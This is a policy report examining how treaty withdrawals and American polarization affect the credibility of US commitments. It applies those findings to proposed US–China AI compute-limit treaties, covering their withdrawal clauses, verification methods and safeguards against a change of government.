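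Governments may learn more from the fate of those without nuclear weapons than from a broken agreement. Crisis Group pointed out in 2022 that the United States had overthrown Saddam Hussein, and that NATO had attacked Muammar Gaddafi's government after it gave up its nuclear program, while Trump treated nuclear-armed North Korea with some deference. The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 strengthen that lesson, and would do so even if the United States had never joined the 2015 deal.

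Skeptics doubt that rivals infer much from how the United States treats third countries. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* summarizes their view that cooperation follows from states' interests and power, and that leaving a treaty has no separate effect. Iran's own behavior gives them some support, because Iran signed the June 2026 memorandum with the president who had left the last deal and bombed the country twice. China signed its 2020 trade agreement with Trump less than two years after he left the Iran deal.

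Schmidt argues that the parties to a broken agreement react more strongly than states that only watched, which puts him between the skeptics and those who think every exit damages a country's reputation everywhere. After the 2018 exit, Iran's president said the United States had destroyed mutual trust, and the other parties expressed disappointment. Among countries outside the deal, Japan worried mainly about whether it could continue, and Australia's prime minister regretted the decision but noted that Trump had long promised it. Both are American allies with reasons to be polite, so their statements are weak evidence of what they privately concluded. The damage is easiest to see in Iran's demand for guarantees. If Schmidt is right, China would judge an American promise on AI more by its own disputes with Washington over chips and tariffs than by what happened to Iran.

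## What exits and polarization cost a country's reputation

Iran demanded guarantees after the United States left the nuclear deal, but one government's reaction is poor evidence of how partners usually respond. Political scientists have used treaty records to test whether other countries cooperate less with a state that has left an agreement. They have also surveyed foreign publics to learn whether divisions between America's parties raise doubts about its promises even when it has broken none.

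### Who should react to an exit

Schmidt compares three theories, which differ on who should cooperate less with the departing state and when.

| Theory | What an exit does | Who cooperates less | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Teaches all states that the leaver's commitments are unreliable | Members and non-members of the treaty | After the exit |
| Experience | Damages relations with the states that the leaver let down | Mainly the treaty's other members | After the exit |
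| By-product | Nothing in itself, since it reflects a change in interests or power | States whose interests no longer fit the leaver's | Usually from before the exit |

Withdrawals are public, so Japan's government can read about a broken promise to Canada as easily as the Canadians can. This makes the reputation theory seem natural. Schmidt developed the experience theory to explain why Japan might not act on the news. The treaty's other members put time and effort into negotiating it, and after an exit they have to defend it in public, which draws them into the dispute. They may also lose money or security. A non-member such as Japan sees only a state using its legal right to leave.

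If the by-product theory is right, a president would gain little goodwill by staying in an unwanted treaty. Partners would cooperate less anyway, because the two sides no longer want the same things.

Scholars who think reputation matters also disagree about how far it extends. George Downs and Michael Jones argued in 2002 that a state has several reputations, which vary by context and subject, so partners could trust it on trade and distrust it on the environment. Others, since Thomas Schelling in the 1960s, have argued that a broken commitment damages a state's credibility everywhere. The dispute matters for AI because the United States has left agreements on climate and arms control but has no binding AI treaty to leave. If Downs and Jones are right, partners should pay more attention to how Washington has handled chips and models than to its two exits from the Paris Agreement.

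### What happened after 222 exits

Schmidt tested the theories on the United Nations Treaty Series, the public register of treaties. The data cover 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010, with 74,255 ratifications and 1,430 withdrawals. In 572 cases, one state left while the other members remained bound. One exit can encourage more, so Schmidt focused on the 222 exits that were the first of their kind.

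The measure of cooperation is how many of the exiting state's existing treaties another state ratifies in a given year. In 1975, for example, Canada ratified four treaties that the United States had already joined, so Canada's score toward the United States that year was four.

Comparing the years before and after an exit could mislead, because ratifications may be falling everywhere for other reasons. Schmidt therefore used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among non-members from the change among members. In his invented example, a state leaves a treaty that has two other members, and four states outside the treaty also have dealings with that state.

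| | Average joins before the exit | Average joins after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fellow members | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Four non-members | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −0.5 |

Members and non-members both joined fewer treaties with the leaver after its exit, but the drop was larger among members by half a treaty per state. Schmidt attributes this extra drop to the exit, which is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. To make this more likely, Schmidt matched each member with non-members that had been similar over the previous four years, including in their trade and treaty ties with the leaver.

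In the real data, fellow members ratified 7.9 percent fewer treaties with the departing country, relative to non-members, over the seven years starting with its announcement. The gap was 5.3 percent after one year and 9.8 percent after four. Non-members' behavior did not noticeably change. These figures come from the author's manuscript. Schmidt's summary for the *American Journal of Political Science*, which published the article, gives the fall as 7 to 8 percent.

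Leaving a treaty does modest damage to a country's reputation. A typical treaty in the data has about 25 members, which together ratified 339 treaties with the departing country over seven years. They would have ratified 368 had it stayed, so the loss is little more than one ratification per member. That would hardly deter a president with a strong reason to leave, although cooperation was still below its old level ten years later.

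Schmidt also reran the analysis as if each exit had happened two years earlier. Cooperation had not fallen before the real exit, although the by-product theory predicts that it would have. A new government that left a treaty and changed many other policies in the same month could still produce this pattern, but only if it offended the treaty's members more than it offended similar non-members.

The harm was about the same whether or not the departing state changed its leader. McGillivray and Smith's model, in which partners forgive a country once the offending leader has gone, would have predicted a recovery after a change of leader. If the United States is typical, a new president will not automatically win back the partners that a predecessor let down.

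Schmidt's measure is an imperfect guide to credibility. It gives a minor technical convention the same weight as an arms control treaty. It also cannot separate distrust from anger, because a government may avoid new treaties with the leaver to punish it, even while believing the leaver would keep them. And a partner that trusts the leaver's promises less but still signs a new treaty with it counts as cooperating fully.

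### Which exits do the most damage

Members reacted more strongly to prominent exits. Schmidt had no direct measure of prominence, so he used four substitutes. Their reaction was stronger when a major power left, when the treaty had at least 20 members, when the UN Secretary-General was its official keeper, and when the treaty was the founding charter of an international organization. An American exit from a broad AI treaty would probably meet at least three of these conditions.

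The effect also depended on the treaty's subject. Leaving a trade or security agreement can directly hurt the remaining members, while the harm from leaving an environmental or human rights agreement is usually more diffuse. Both kinds of exit reduced later cooperation on similar subjects. But after a country left an economic or security treaty, the remaining members also joined fewer environmental and human rights treaties with it. Exits from environmental and human rights treaties had a much weaker effect on economic and security cooperation, and some of that decline had begun before the exit.

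This result partly supports Downs and Jones. The damage from environmental exits stayed mostly within related subjects, as their argument predicts, but the damage from economic and security exits spread beyond them. The evidence on security exits is limited, because only 9 of the 222 exits were from security treaties, compared with 121 from economic ones. The spillover also shrank when Schmidt removed treaties that covered both kinds of subject.

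On this evidence, the American exits from the Paris Agreement should do less harm to a future AI agreement than a broken trade or arms control deal would. But the distinction between members and non-members now does little to limit the damage to the United States, because nearly every government belongs to the Paris Agreement. Schmidt's data end before the American exits, and the study does not establish whether the damage grows with each treaty a country leaves.

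### France in 1966

Schmidt examined in detail France's exit from NATO's status of forces agreement, which sets the legal position of troops stationed in other members' countries. President Charles de Gaulle announced the exit in March 1966 and told American forces to leave, but France remained in the alliance. NATO had been preparing for the move since 1965, so the announcement should not have changed anyone's estimate of French reliability very much.

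The allies were furious all the same. Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked de Gaulle whether the order included the dead Americans in military cemeteries. President Lyndon Johnson told officials to avoid recriminations and reprisals, but senior Americans and West Germans still wanted to punish France and pressed for tougher terms in the talks that followed. Friendly countries outside NATO said little. Schmidt found 46 articles on France and NATO in *The Japan Times* that March and April, and none reported a statement by a Japanese official. The Soviet ambassador in Paris said his country would be happy to sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty with France, which suggests that the withdrawal had not taught Moscow to distrust French commitments.

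NATO members also joined fewer multilateral treaties with France, relative to non-members, from 1966. Their cooperation stayed low until de Gaulle's death in 1970 and had recovered by 1972. This looks like the leader-specific punishment in McGillivray and Smith's model, but Schmidt thinks the recovery may be unusual because changes of leader mattered little in the other cases.

France's allies went ahead without it. The United States used France's isolation to complete a round of tariff cuts, and joined the Soviet Union and others in concluding the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which France did not join until 1992. *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law* (Schmidt, 2024) describes a similar pair of effects when countries leave treaties. The remaining members reform the treaty so that cooperation can continue, but their damaged relations with the leaver hinder negotiations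 on other subjects. An AI treaty could be harder to repair in this way, because no reform would make up for losing the country that has the leading developers.

### Doubts before any exit

Partners may also lose confidence in a country that has not left any agreement if they expect its next government to want different policies. In October 2018 Myrick tested this on about 2,000 adults in Britain, where close ties with the United States should make opinions hard to change. One group read that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagree about policy, another read that they increasingly dislike each other, and a control group read neither text. All three groups then rated six statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Myrick worded half of the statements negatively and reversed those scores, so the table states all six positively.

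| Statement | Control group's average | Change after text on policy disagreement | Change after text on mutual dislike |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States would come to my country's aid | 4.75 | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| It keeps its commitments to foreign countries | 3.24 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| My country should join it in future agreements | 4.33 | −0.18 | −0.03 |
| It will be a reliable future partner | 3.85 | −0.22 | −0.08 |
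| I trust it to do what is right in world politics | 3.29 | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| We should look to it for leadership | 3.10 | −0.17 | +0.01 |

The text on policy disagreement had a statistically detectable effect on responses to the last four statements, though only barely for the one on leadership. The effects were small, about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). In another version of the analysis, the same text made people 7 percentage points more likely to disagree that the United States would be a reliable partner. The text on mutual dislike had no detectable effect.

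Myrick concludes that polarization threatens future agreements more than existing defense promises, but the experiment supports this only weakly. Support for future agreements fell by 0.18 and belief that the United States would come to Britain's aid fell by 0.13, each with a margin of error of about 0.17. The experiment detected only the first effect, but it did not show that the two effects differ.

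The contrast between the two texts has the same statistical weakness, but it fits the repeated game with elections, where the risk of reversal comes from differences over policy. On that model, a country would be a safer partner if its two parties hated each other but wanted the same AI agreement than if they were polite but disagreed about it.

Polarization may also weaken the penalty for breaking a promise, because the audience costs in Fearon's theory depend on voters who would punish their own side. Before the 2024 election, Myrick asked 4,000 Americans to judge how a hypothetical President Harris or President Trump had handled a crisis with an adversary. People tended to approve of a response from their own party's president and disapprove of the same response from the other party's president. Myrick (2026), in *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, takes this as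 a sign that voters hold leaders less accountable for foreign policy as partisan identities strengthen.

### A less reassuring result on defense

A larger study, Webley-Brown and Sukin's *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad?* (2025), did find that political division lowers trust in existing defense promises. It surveyed about 6,000 people in Australia, Britain, India, Israel and the United States in August 2024. Each read about an imaginary American government in 2028. The researchers randomly varied the president's party and extremism, which party controlled Congress, and how polarized the public was. Respondents then rated the government and its promise to protect their country from nuclear threats. Americans rated the promise to allies instead.

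| Feature of the imaginary government | Favorable view of it (percentage points) | Belief that its nuclear protection is reliable (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Highly polarized public | −17.6 | −5.3 |
| Very partisan president | −14.6 | −4.0 |
| Congress and presidency under different parties | −8.7 | −4.0 |
| Democratic instead of Republican Congress | +4.1 | No clear effect |
| Democratic instead of Republican president | No clear effect | No clear effect |

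Respondents cared more about division than about which party held the White House. One wrote that polarization could make allies "worry about future shifts in leadership or partisan reversals." If governments think the same way, electing a president who favors international agreements will restore only part of the country's credibility, because partners will still be thinking about the next election.

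Several differences could explain why Webley-Brown and Sukin found an effect on defense where Myrick did not. Their sample was three times as large and came from more countries, and they asked about nuclear protection, which requires an ally to believe that the United States would risk its own cities. A smaller survey in Britain and the United States in June 2025, after Trump's return, produced broadly similar results.

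The wording probably inflated the largest effects. The survey defined a "very partisan" president as one with extreme beliefs, and few people would react warmly to that description of any leader. The researchers interviewed everyone in English, which makes the Indian and Israeli samples less representative. The margins of error are based on differences among only five countries, too few for the usual calculation to be reliable. The drop in trust in nuclear protection matters more for American credibility, and it is much smaller than the drop in general liking.

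### How rivals respond to American divisions

Myrick and Wang, in *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry* (2024), found no robust evidence that polarization in the United States emboldens its rivals, though American officials often warn that it does. In March 2022 they surveyed 2,046 adults in mainland China. Half first read an illustrated text about extreme polarization in the United States, including the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The text was adapted from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

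Chinese respondents who had read about party disagreement were no more likely than the others to want China to be assertive toward the United States, either in general or over Taiwan and the South China Sea. They did not expect the United States to become weaker or less active abroad. Both groups were equally confident in their predictions of American policy, averaging 75 to 80 out of 100. In Britain, reading about party disagreement seems to have made American policy look less dependable, but the Chinese respondents mostly treated it as a domestic matter.

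Myrick and Wang examined how eight rival governments, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, behaved after the Capitol attack. They used a database of news reports to compare the governments' actions toward the United States with those toward other countries. The rivals became more hostile to the United States for about ten days, mainly in words. Chinese officials, for example, mocked American double standards on the protests in Hong Kong. The researchers found no lasting change in the 60 days they studied.

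Neither test covered agreements. A Chinese citizen could see no reason for a tougher policy and still think it foolish to scrap computing hardware in return for an American president's promise. The study weakens the claim that American divisions invite aggression, but it provides almost no evidence about whether China discounts American commitments.

### Blaming the leader or the country

Approval ratings can recover quickly when a president leaves, which suggests that people abroad partly separate the leader from the country. *Foreign Policy Failures and Global Attitudes Towards Great Powers* (Myrick and Marble, 2026) reports that worldwide approval of American leadership rose by about 12 percentage points when Biden replaced Trump in January 2021.

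One study looks mainly at the American withdrawal from Afghanistan in August 2021, using 17,258 interviews in 24 countries from the month before Kabul fell to the Taliban and the month after. Approval of American leadership dropped by 4.7 points. Approval of Russian and Chinese leadership did not rise correspondingly, so people who thought less of Washington did not simply shift their approval to its rivals.

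Those countries' governments already knew that American troops were leaving, so the drop mostly reflects how badly the withdrawal went and how much attention it received. Such a failure doesn't necessarily make every ally feel less safe. Myrick and Marble cite experiments in which South Koreans became more confident in American protection when they recognized that leaving Afghanistan could free resources for East Asia.

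The recovery in approval under Biden is compatible with Schmidt's finding that a change of leader did little to repair cooperation. Survey respondents can approve of a new president simply because their mood has changed, but a government that joins a treaty has to accept obligations that may outlast that president.

### From public opinion to government decisions

Surveys are useful here because nobody can observe the agreements that governments decided not to propose. A survey experiment can also isolate one cause, whereas an ordinary poll that found Britons distrusting the United States in 2018 could not have separated the effect of party conflict from dislike of Trump.

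But the ministers and officials who make agreements know things that survey respondents do not. A British official can read the withdrawal clause, ask American colleagues what Congress will fund, and compare the promise with British intelligence. Officials may be less alarmed than the public because they see how much routine cooperation continues, or more alarmed because they see how easily a president could end it, and Myrick says it is unclear which.

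Public opinion still affects governments, because voters choose leaders and leaders try to anticipate what voters will accept. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment in which public support made British members of parliament and British and American government employees more willing to endorse a nuclear first strike on a country without nuclear weapons. So public opinion can probably also influence officials on an AI agreement, at least once the public has an opinion about one.

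Public opinion is less closely tied to policy in China. Officials there sometimes respond to the public, and the government relies partly on nationalism for support, but citizens cannot vote Xi Jinping out over a bad deal. The 2,046 respondents were also more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. Their answers are therefore a weak guide to how Chinese negotiators would judge an American promise.

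No survey can convert a change of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale into a number of inspections or a quantity of chips. The practical effect would also depend on the deal. A slight loss of confidence could end a deal that was barely worth keeping but make no difference to a stronger one.

### Why the cost for AI could be larger or smaller

The average treaty exit in Schmidt's data is minor compared with the collapse of a serious AI agreement. Many of the treaties had little political importance, and few concerned security. An American exit that left partners restraining their AI development alone would resemble a major power leaving a security treaty, the case in which Schmidt's theory predicts the strongest reaction.

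The treaty data also leave out the forms that American AI commitments have taken. The register omits political declarations, and it does not show when states stop complying without giving notice. The deals with China are bilateral, and Schmidt excluded bilateral treaties because the register seldom shows which side ended them. A partner might forgive an abandoned declaration more easily than an abandoned treaty, because it expected less from the declaration. It might also treat a pattern of abandoned declarations as a reason to stop making them.

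There are equally good reasons to expect a smaller effect. A country loses little by skipping one of hundreds of multilateral treaties, but it cannot easily find another supplier of the best chips and models. After the export directive on Fable 5, allied leaders complained that the United States was unreliable and asked for more access in the same week. They may strongly doubt the next American promise and still accept it, because the alternative is worse.

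The parties may also disagree less about AI than the experiments assume. In the 2026 interview, Myrick lists investment in technological competitiveness among the areas where Republicans and Democrats in Congress still cooperate, and notes that both the Trump and Biden administrations made it a priority. Partners can reasonably expect that effort to survive the next election. They have less reason to expect a promise to hold American AI back to survive, because it would compete with a goal both parties share.

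## Withdrawal clauses and verification in proposed AI treaties

Researchers have begun drafting treaties that would include an American promise to hold back its AI, the kind of promise partners have least reason to trust. Two of these proposals differ sharply on how long the promise should last and how a country could leave the treaty.

### Two drafts

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose to stop progress toward AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders argue that building such a system with current methods would lead to human extinction. The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so either could block a decision. The main rules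 are:

- No country may allow a training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. That is a hundredth of the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order, and about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used.
- Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring.
- Owners must keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility.
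- Governments must ban research into methods that would get more capable models out of the same computing power.

Finke assumes a simpler agreement, in which NATO members and China limit the computing power used to train a model. The proposal does not specify a number for the limit and focuses on how the limit should end.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited, with a review conference every three years | Five years, with a possible extension of two |
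| How the limits loosen | The Executive Council agrees to change them | The parties agree on conditions that a new organization proposes |
| Reason for leaving | Extraordinary events that endanger a country's supreme interests | Extraordinary events |
| Notice | 12 months | 4 months |
| Duties before leaving | Give up or disable large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment | None beyond notice |
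| After the exit | Others may use sanctions, sabotage or force to stop dangerous AI development | No special measures |

Requiring a country to cite extraordinary events before it withdraws would hardly restrain a hostile president. Scher and colleagues copy this requirement from arms control treaties, which let the departing country decide whether such events have occurred. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty under such a clause. A new president could cite a rival's progress in AI, so the notice period and the duties a country must fulfill before leaving matter much more than the stated reason.

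### Why Finke chose four months

Finke recommends a notice period of four months, based on the scenario described earlier, in which a country outside the agreement buys enough chips for the largest permitted training run. Members need to be free of the limit before that country builds a data center and catches up. The fastest construction of a frontier data center took about four months, although the shortest planned time at gigawatt scale is 12 months. Finke adds that the right notice period would change if construction became faster or if members could reliably monitor outsiders' computing power.

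Four months' notice is short for treaties in general but ordinary for arms control. It falls at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau (2010) studied in *Exit, No Exit*. Drawing on the same study, Helfer reports in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that 60 percent of a random sample of 142 treaties had an exit clause, and that the usual notice was six or twelve months. More than half of the security agreements had no exit clause. Among arms control treaties, New START required three months' notice and the ABM Treaty six.

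Finke does not factor American elections into the calculation. Four months' notice suits a member that has to leave quickly, but a partner left behind would want enough warning to restore its own program. If the partner has to build a data center and construction takes a year, four months' notice leaves it exposed for eight months.

Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up. A member could then withdraw only on narrow grounds in general treaty law, such as an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances. Finke points to the relative success of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships and which no member could end before December 31, 1936. However, several members violated the spirit or the terms of that treaty, so barring withdrawal did not guarantee compliance.

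### The price of an easy exit

A right to withdraw encourages governments to commit to more, but gives each less reason to invest in complying, because the others can leave too. Helfer describes the negotiators' task as making withdrawal hard enough that members don't quit whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, but easy enough that governments are willing to join and don't break the rules when compliance becomes more burdensome.

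An economic model in *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* gives a similar result. When deeper cooperation affects the chance that a country will leave, the possibility of exit lowers the best initial level of cooperation, but never so far that no country would ever want to leave. On that reasoning, negotiators who fear an American reversal should ask for a somewhat looser compute limit and accept some risk of exit.

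A treaty can also let a country leave quickly while keeping some of its obligations in force. Many investment treaties protect existing investments for ten, fifteen or twenty years after the treaty ends. An AI agreement could similarly oblige the United States to keep servicing chips and models that partners had already built on, much like the wind-down period Iran wanted. Longer obligations would remain in force through more elections. *Balancing International Commitments and Democratic Accountability* (Huikuri and Shim, 2025) treats the length of these commitments as a choice between the two goals in its title.

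### Escape clauses

An escape clause lets a government under pressure at home suspend an obligation without breaking or leaving the treaty. Under the original world trade rules, a country that used the escape clause to protect an industry had to compensate the exporters it hurt or accept equivalent retaliation.

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, explain why the clause has to cost something. In their model, two governments first bargain over the penalty for using it. They then set their trade barriers again and again, while domestic pressure for protection rises and falls unpredictably. A simplified version shows how the size of the penalty matters. Let *g* be what a government gains at home by breaking the rule now, *k* the penalty for using the clause, and *V* the value of continued cooperation. The government's choices are worth:

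- *V* if it obeys
- *g* − *k* + *V* if it uses the clause
- *g* if it abandons the agreement

A government prefers using the clause to obeying the rule when the pressure to break the rule, *g*, is greater than the penalty for using the clause, *k*. It prefers using the clause to abandoning the agreement when *k* is less than the value of staying in, *V*. Suppose *V* is 10. With a penalty of 1, the government suspends the rule whenever the pressure exceeds 1, so the agreement achieves little. With a penalty of 12, it never uses the clause and leaves the agreement whenever the pressure exceeds 10. With a penalty of 4, it resists ordinary pressure, but if a crisis raises the pressure to 11, it accepts the penalty and stays in.

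Rosendorff and Milner conclude that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach and more durable, particularly when leaders cannot predict domestic politics. Neither Finke's recommendation nor the exit article by Scher and colleagues would let a member temporarily suspend its obligations in return for accepting a penalty, so a president who needed temporary relief would have to withdraw or persuade the other members to change the rules.

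An escape clause would do little, however, to stop a hostile successor from withdrawing. A president who sees no value in the agreement would quit rather than accept any penalty for using the clause. The clause protects against a breach by a government that wants to keep its promise but is under pressure to break it.

The idea also does not carry over fully from trade to AI, because a government can remove a tariff after a crisis, but a model trained during a suspension stays trained. The penalty would have to account for that lasting advantage, perhaps by allowing every other member a training run of the same size.

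### End dates

Governments usually insure against uncertainty by giving an agreement a fixed end date. In the random sample in *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016), over 80 percent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones had one. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) explains that governments may refuse to commit at all if they expect circumstances to change what they gain. An end date limits how long a bad bargain can last. Under the coffee agreements described earlier, Brazil's share of export quotas fell from 39.2 percent in 1962 to 30.8 percent in 1983, and cooperation continued.

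End dates also shorten negotiations. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate. A president with a year left in office may therefore be able to finish a five-year deal but not a permanent one.

AI negotiators have a further reason to revisit a treaty's terms, because a limit on computing power becomes less effective as methods improve. According to Scher and colleagues, better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's amount each year. If that continued for five years, a run at the limit could produce a model that would have needed 243 times as much computation at the start. To slow this, their draft bans research, whereas Finke accepts that AI will keep improving under the limit.

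Finke warns that a known end date lets developers who expect the agreement to lapse prepare for a burst of training on the day it does. Companies would also know when to lobby governments against renewal. A hostile president has to withdraw from a permanent treaty, but can let a temporary one expire by refusing to extend it.

### What verification can and cannot do

To check a compute limit, inspectors would have to find the chips and then determine what the chips were doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews ways of doing both.

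Inspectors could start on the first task now by visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras. Future chips might report their location by exchanging signals with servers around the world. The time each signal took would show roughly how far away the chip was. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its position, and present chips are probably not secure enough to stop a determined government from doing this.

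The second task is harder. One method is to account for a data center's chip-hours. An H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, a prohibited run of 10²⁴ operations would take about 560,000 chip-hours. A data center with 1,000 such chips has about 8.8 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors would need to account for roughly 94 percent of them to rule out one hidden run. They could check the owner's records by repeating some of the work in a facility that both sides trusted, but no such facility exists yet.

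Another method is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. Answering users' questions moves little data into or out of a group, while training one model across many groups moves a lot. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links and a very slow external one could therefore serve users but not contribute efficiently to a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would make this possible. They expect most other methods to need years of research, except for interviews and whistleblower protections, which have strong precedents.

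Verification deters cheating by making detection likely. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a country must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council approves the inspection by consensus. The United States or China could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory, which weakens deterrence. The other country would still have routine monitoring and its intelligence agencies to detect cheating.

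Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their detection methods would not prevent open violations, but verification can still reduce the harm from an announced withdrawal. Inspectors who have counted a country's chips can tell its partners how quickly it could start a large training run, and they might see preparations before the country gives formal notice. But they would normally leave when the withdrawal took effect, which is when the partners would most want to know what the country was doing.

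### Devices against a change of government

Keeping a promise alive after a hostile president takes office requires something that makes leaving difficult or expensive. The table compares the main possibilities.

| Device | Who must agree | What undoing it would cost a successor | Democratic or sovereignty objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compute limit in a federal statute | Both houses of Congress and the president | Winning a vote to repeal it | Repeal is hard even if most voters want it |
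| A law restricting withdrawal | Both houses and the president | Winning approval in Congress, or a fight in court | An elected president may be unable to carry out a promised exit |
| Step-by-step obligations | Both governments, again at each step | The partner's next concession | A successor cannot take back secrets already disclosed |
| Chips in a third country | Both governments, the host and the chips' owners | Losing the chips | A foreign government holds national infrastructure |
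| Jointly held technical keys | Both governments and the chipmakers | Losing computing power until unlocked chips are available | A rival can shut down domestic services |
| Company commitments | Each company | Little, if the company is willing to drop them | Unelected executives make public policy |
| State laws | A state's legislature and governor | A federal law or a successful lawsuit | One state's voters set rules that affect the whole country |

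In a statute approving an agreement, Congress could also require American developers to respect the compute limit. That requirement would remain law even if a president left the agreement. After a withdrawal, China would lose its inspections and any promise about the US government's own training runs, but private companies would still face the limit. A hostile president could weaken the law by cutting the staff who enforce it. Congress could also provide that the limit lapses if China exceeds it, so that American companies would not be bound while Chinese ones went ahead.

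The U.S. Code's *Limitation on withdrawal from the North Atlantic Treaty Organization*, enacted in 2023, forbids a president to suspend, terminate, denounce or withdraw from NATO's founding treaty without the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. It also bars spending on a withdrawal, as the Congressional Research Service's *The North Atlantic Treaty* explains. The president must give two congressional committees at least 180 days' written notice before acting, according to the website PolicyRisk. The treaty requires a further year's notice, so a lawful exit would take about eighteen months.

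Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat who sponsored the law with the Republican Marco Rubio, said it would reassure allies who worry that policy changes with each president, Army Times reported. According to Lawfare, the sponsors wanted to put Congress in the strongest possible position to sue. The Justice Department's opinion that presidents alone control withdrawal does not bind a court, the Congressional Research Service notes.

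The law faced its first serious threat in April 2026, when Trump, angry that allies had not helped reopen the Strait of Hormuz, said he was "absolutely" considering leaving NATO. Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Sponsored Law Now Blocking Trump From Exiting NATO* (2026) described the law as a major obstacle. Trump gave a televised address that night but did not announce a withdrawal, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026). The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that the law works, because Trump may have made the threat to put pressure on allies, and leaving would have had serious drawbacks even without the law.

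In September 2026 Representatives Jimmy Panetta, a Democrat, and Joe Wilson, a Republican, introduced the NATO Shield Act to add further protection against a US withdrawal from NATO. The bill would require a president to consult Congress within 72 hours of considering withdrawal, and would end any withdrawal after 30 days unless Congress approved it (Raufoglu, 2026, *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill*).

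A law restricting withdrawal from an AI treaty, like the one Congress passed for NATO, would face two difficulties. NATO had existed for about 75 years and had established bases when Congress acted, whereas a new compute limit would have few defenders. A president could also stay in the treaty but do little to carry it out, so the law would need to guarantee funding and access for inspectors as well as restrict formal withdrawal.

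**Step-by-step obligations.** Scher and colleagues outline a process that starts with joint declarations and a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two governments would then exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and warn each other of large training runs. They would accept limits, test ways of verifying them and put the full treaty into force only later. If a successor government stopped at any stage, the partner could stop too, having given up little more than it had received. Democratic objections are also weakest here, because each new government decides again whether to continue. But the limits come late, and a government hostile to the agreement may take office before they take effect.

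**Chips in third countries.** Scher and colleagues suggest a version of Patell and Guest's escrow in which a host country could confiscate or destroy AI hardware if its owner left the agreement. This version would face the same political difficulties. The deposit would also lose value as better chips came out, so the United States would lose less by leaving with each year that it did not add to the deposit. The partners would also depend on the host's next government as well as the next American one.

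Scher and colleagues describe two versions of jointly held keys. In one, the United States and China could install switches that let either country permanently shut down the other's large clusters. In the other, chipmakers could build new chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep working. If one country left the treaty, the others would stop approving its chips.

Unlike inspection, a system that let treaty parties disable each other's AI technology would work against an exit that a president announced openly. It would also let China threaten American hospitals, companies and armed forces in a dispute over Taiwan, and give the United States the same power over China. Renewable approvals are safer than permanent off switches because the parties can correct a mistake. But either would be an obvious target for hackers and would need much more secure hardware than exists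 today. Remote disabling also raises the strongest democratic objection, since Americans could elect a president to leave the treaty and find that leaving disabled the technology they wanted to use.

Companies could make their promises harder to drop by writing them into contracts with foreign customers, who could then sue over a breach. But a company facing faster competitors would want to renegotiate, and a president hostile to those promises could offer it government contracts for the models it had promised not to build.

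State law is harder to abandon. California, home to several of the leading developers, passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest ones to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. But that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them. The Constitution also bars states from making treaties and requires Congress's consent for their agreements with foreign governments, so California could keep a rule that matched a treaty but could not, on its own, promise China that it would.

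### A limit agreed in a president's last year

If a treaty between the United States and China limiting compute took effect on January 20 of a presidential election year, a president who campaigned against it could take office exactly a year later and give notice of withdrawal that day.

Under Finke's terms, the United States is free of the limit on May 20, sixteen months after it began. Until then, American developers may not start a training run above the limit, but they can buy chips, prepare data and build. China can do the same, because the agreement did not require it to give up its hardware. If China gives notice the same week as the United States, both can resume at almost the same time. The agreement will have paused large training runs in both countries for only sixteen months, and a rush may follow.

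The successor could also let the five years run out, refusing to agree on conditions for loosening the limit or on an extension. The period would end on the day the following president took office.

Under the terms proposed by Scher and colleagues, the United States stays in the treaty until the following January, two years after the limit began. During the year of notice, it must ship its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad or make them permanently unusable, giving up hardware worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A president who wants to leave to train stronger models would not comply, so the realistic choices are to stay or to break the treaty openly.

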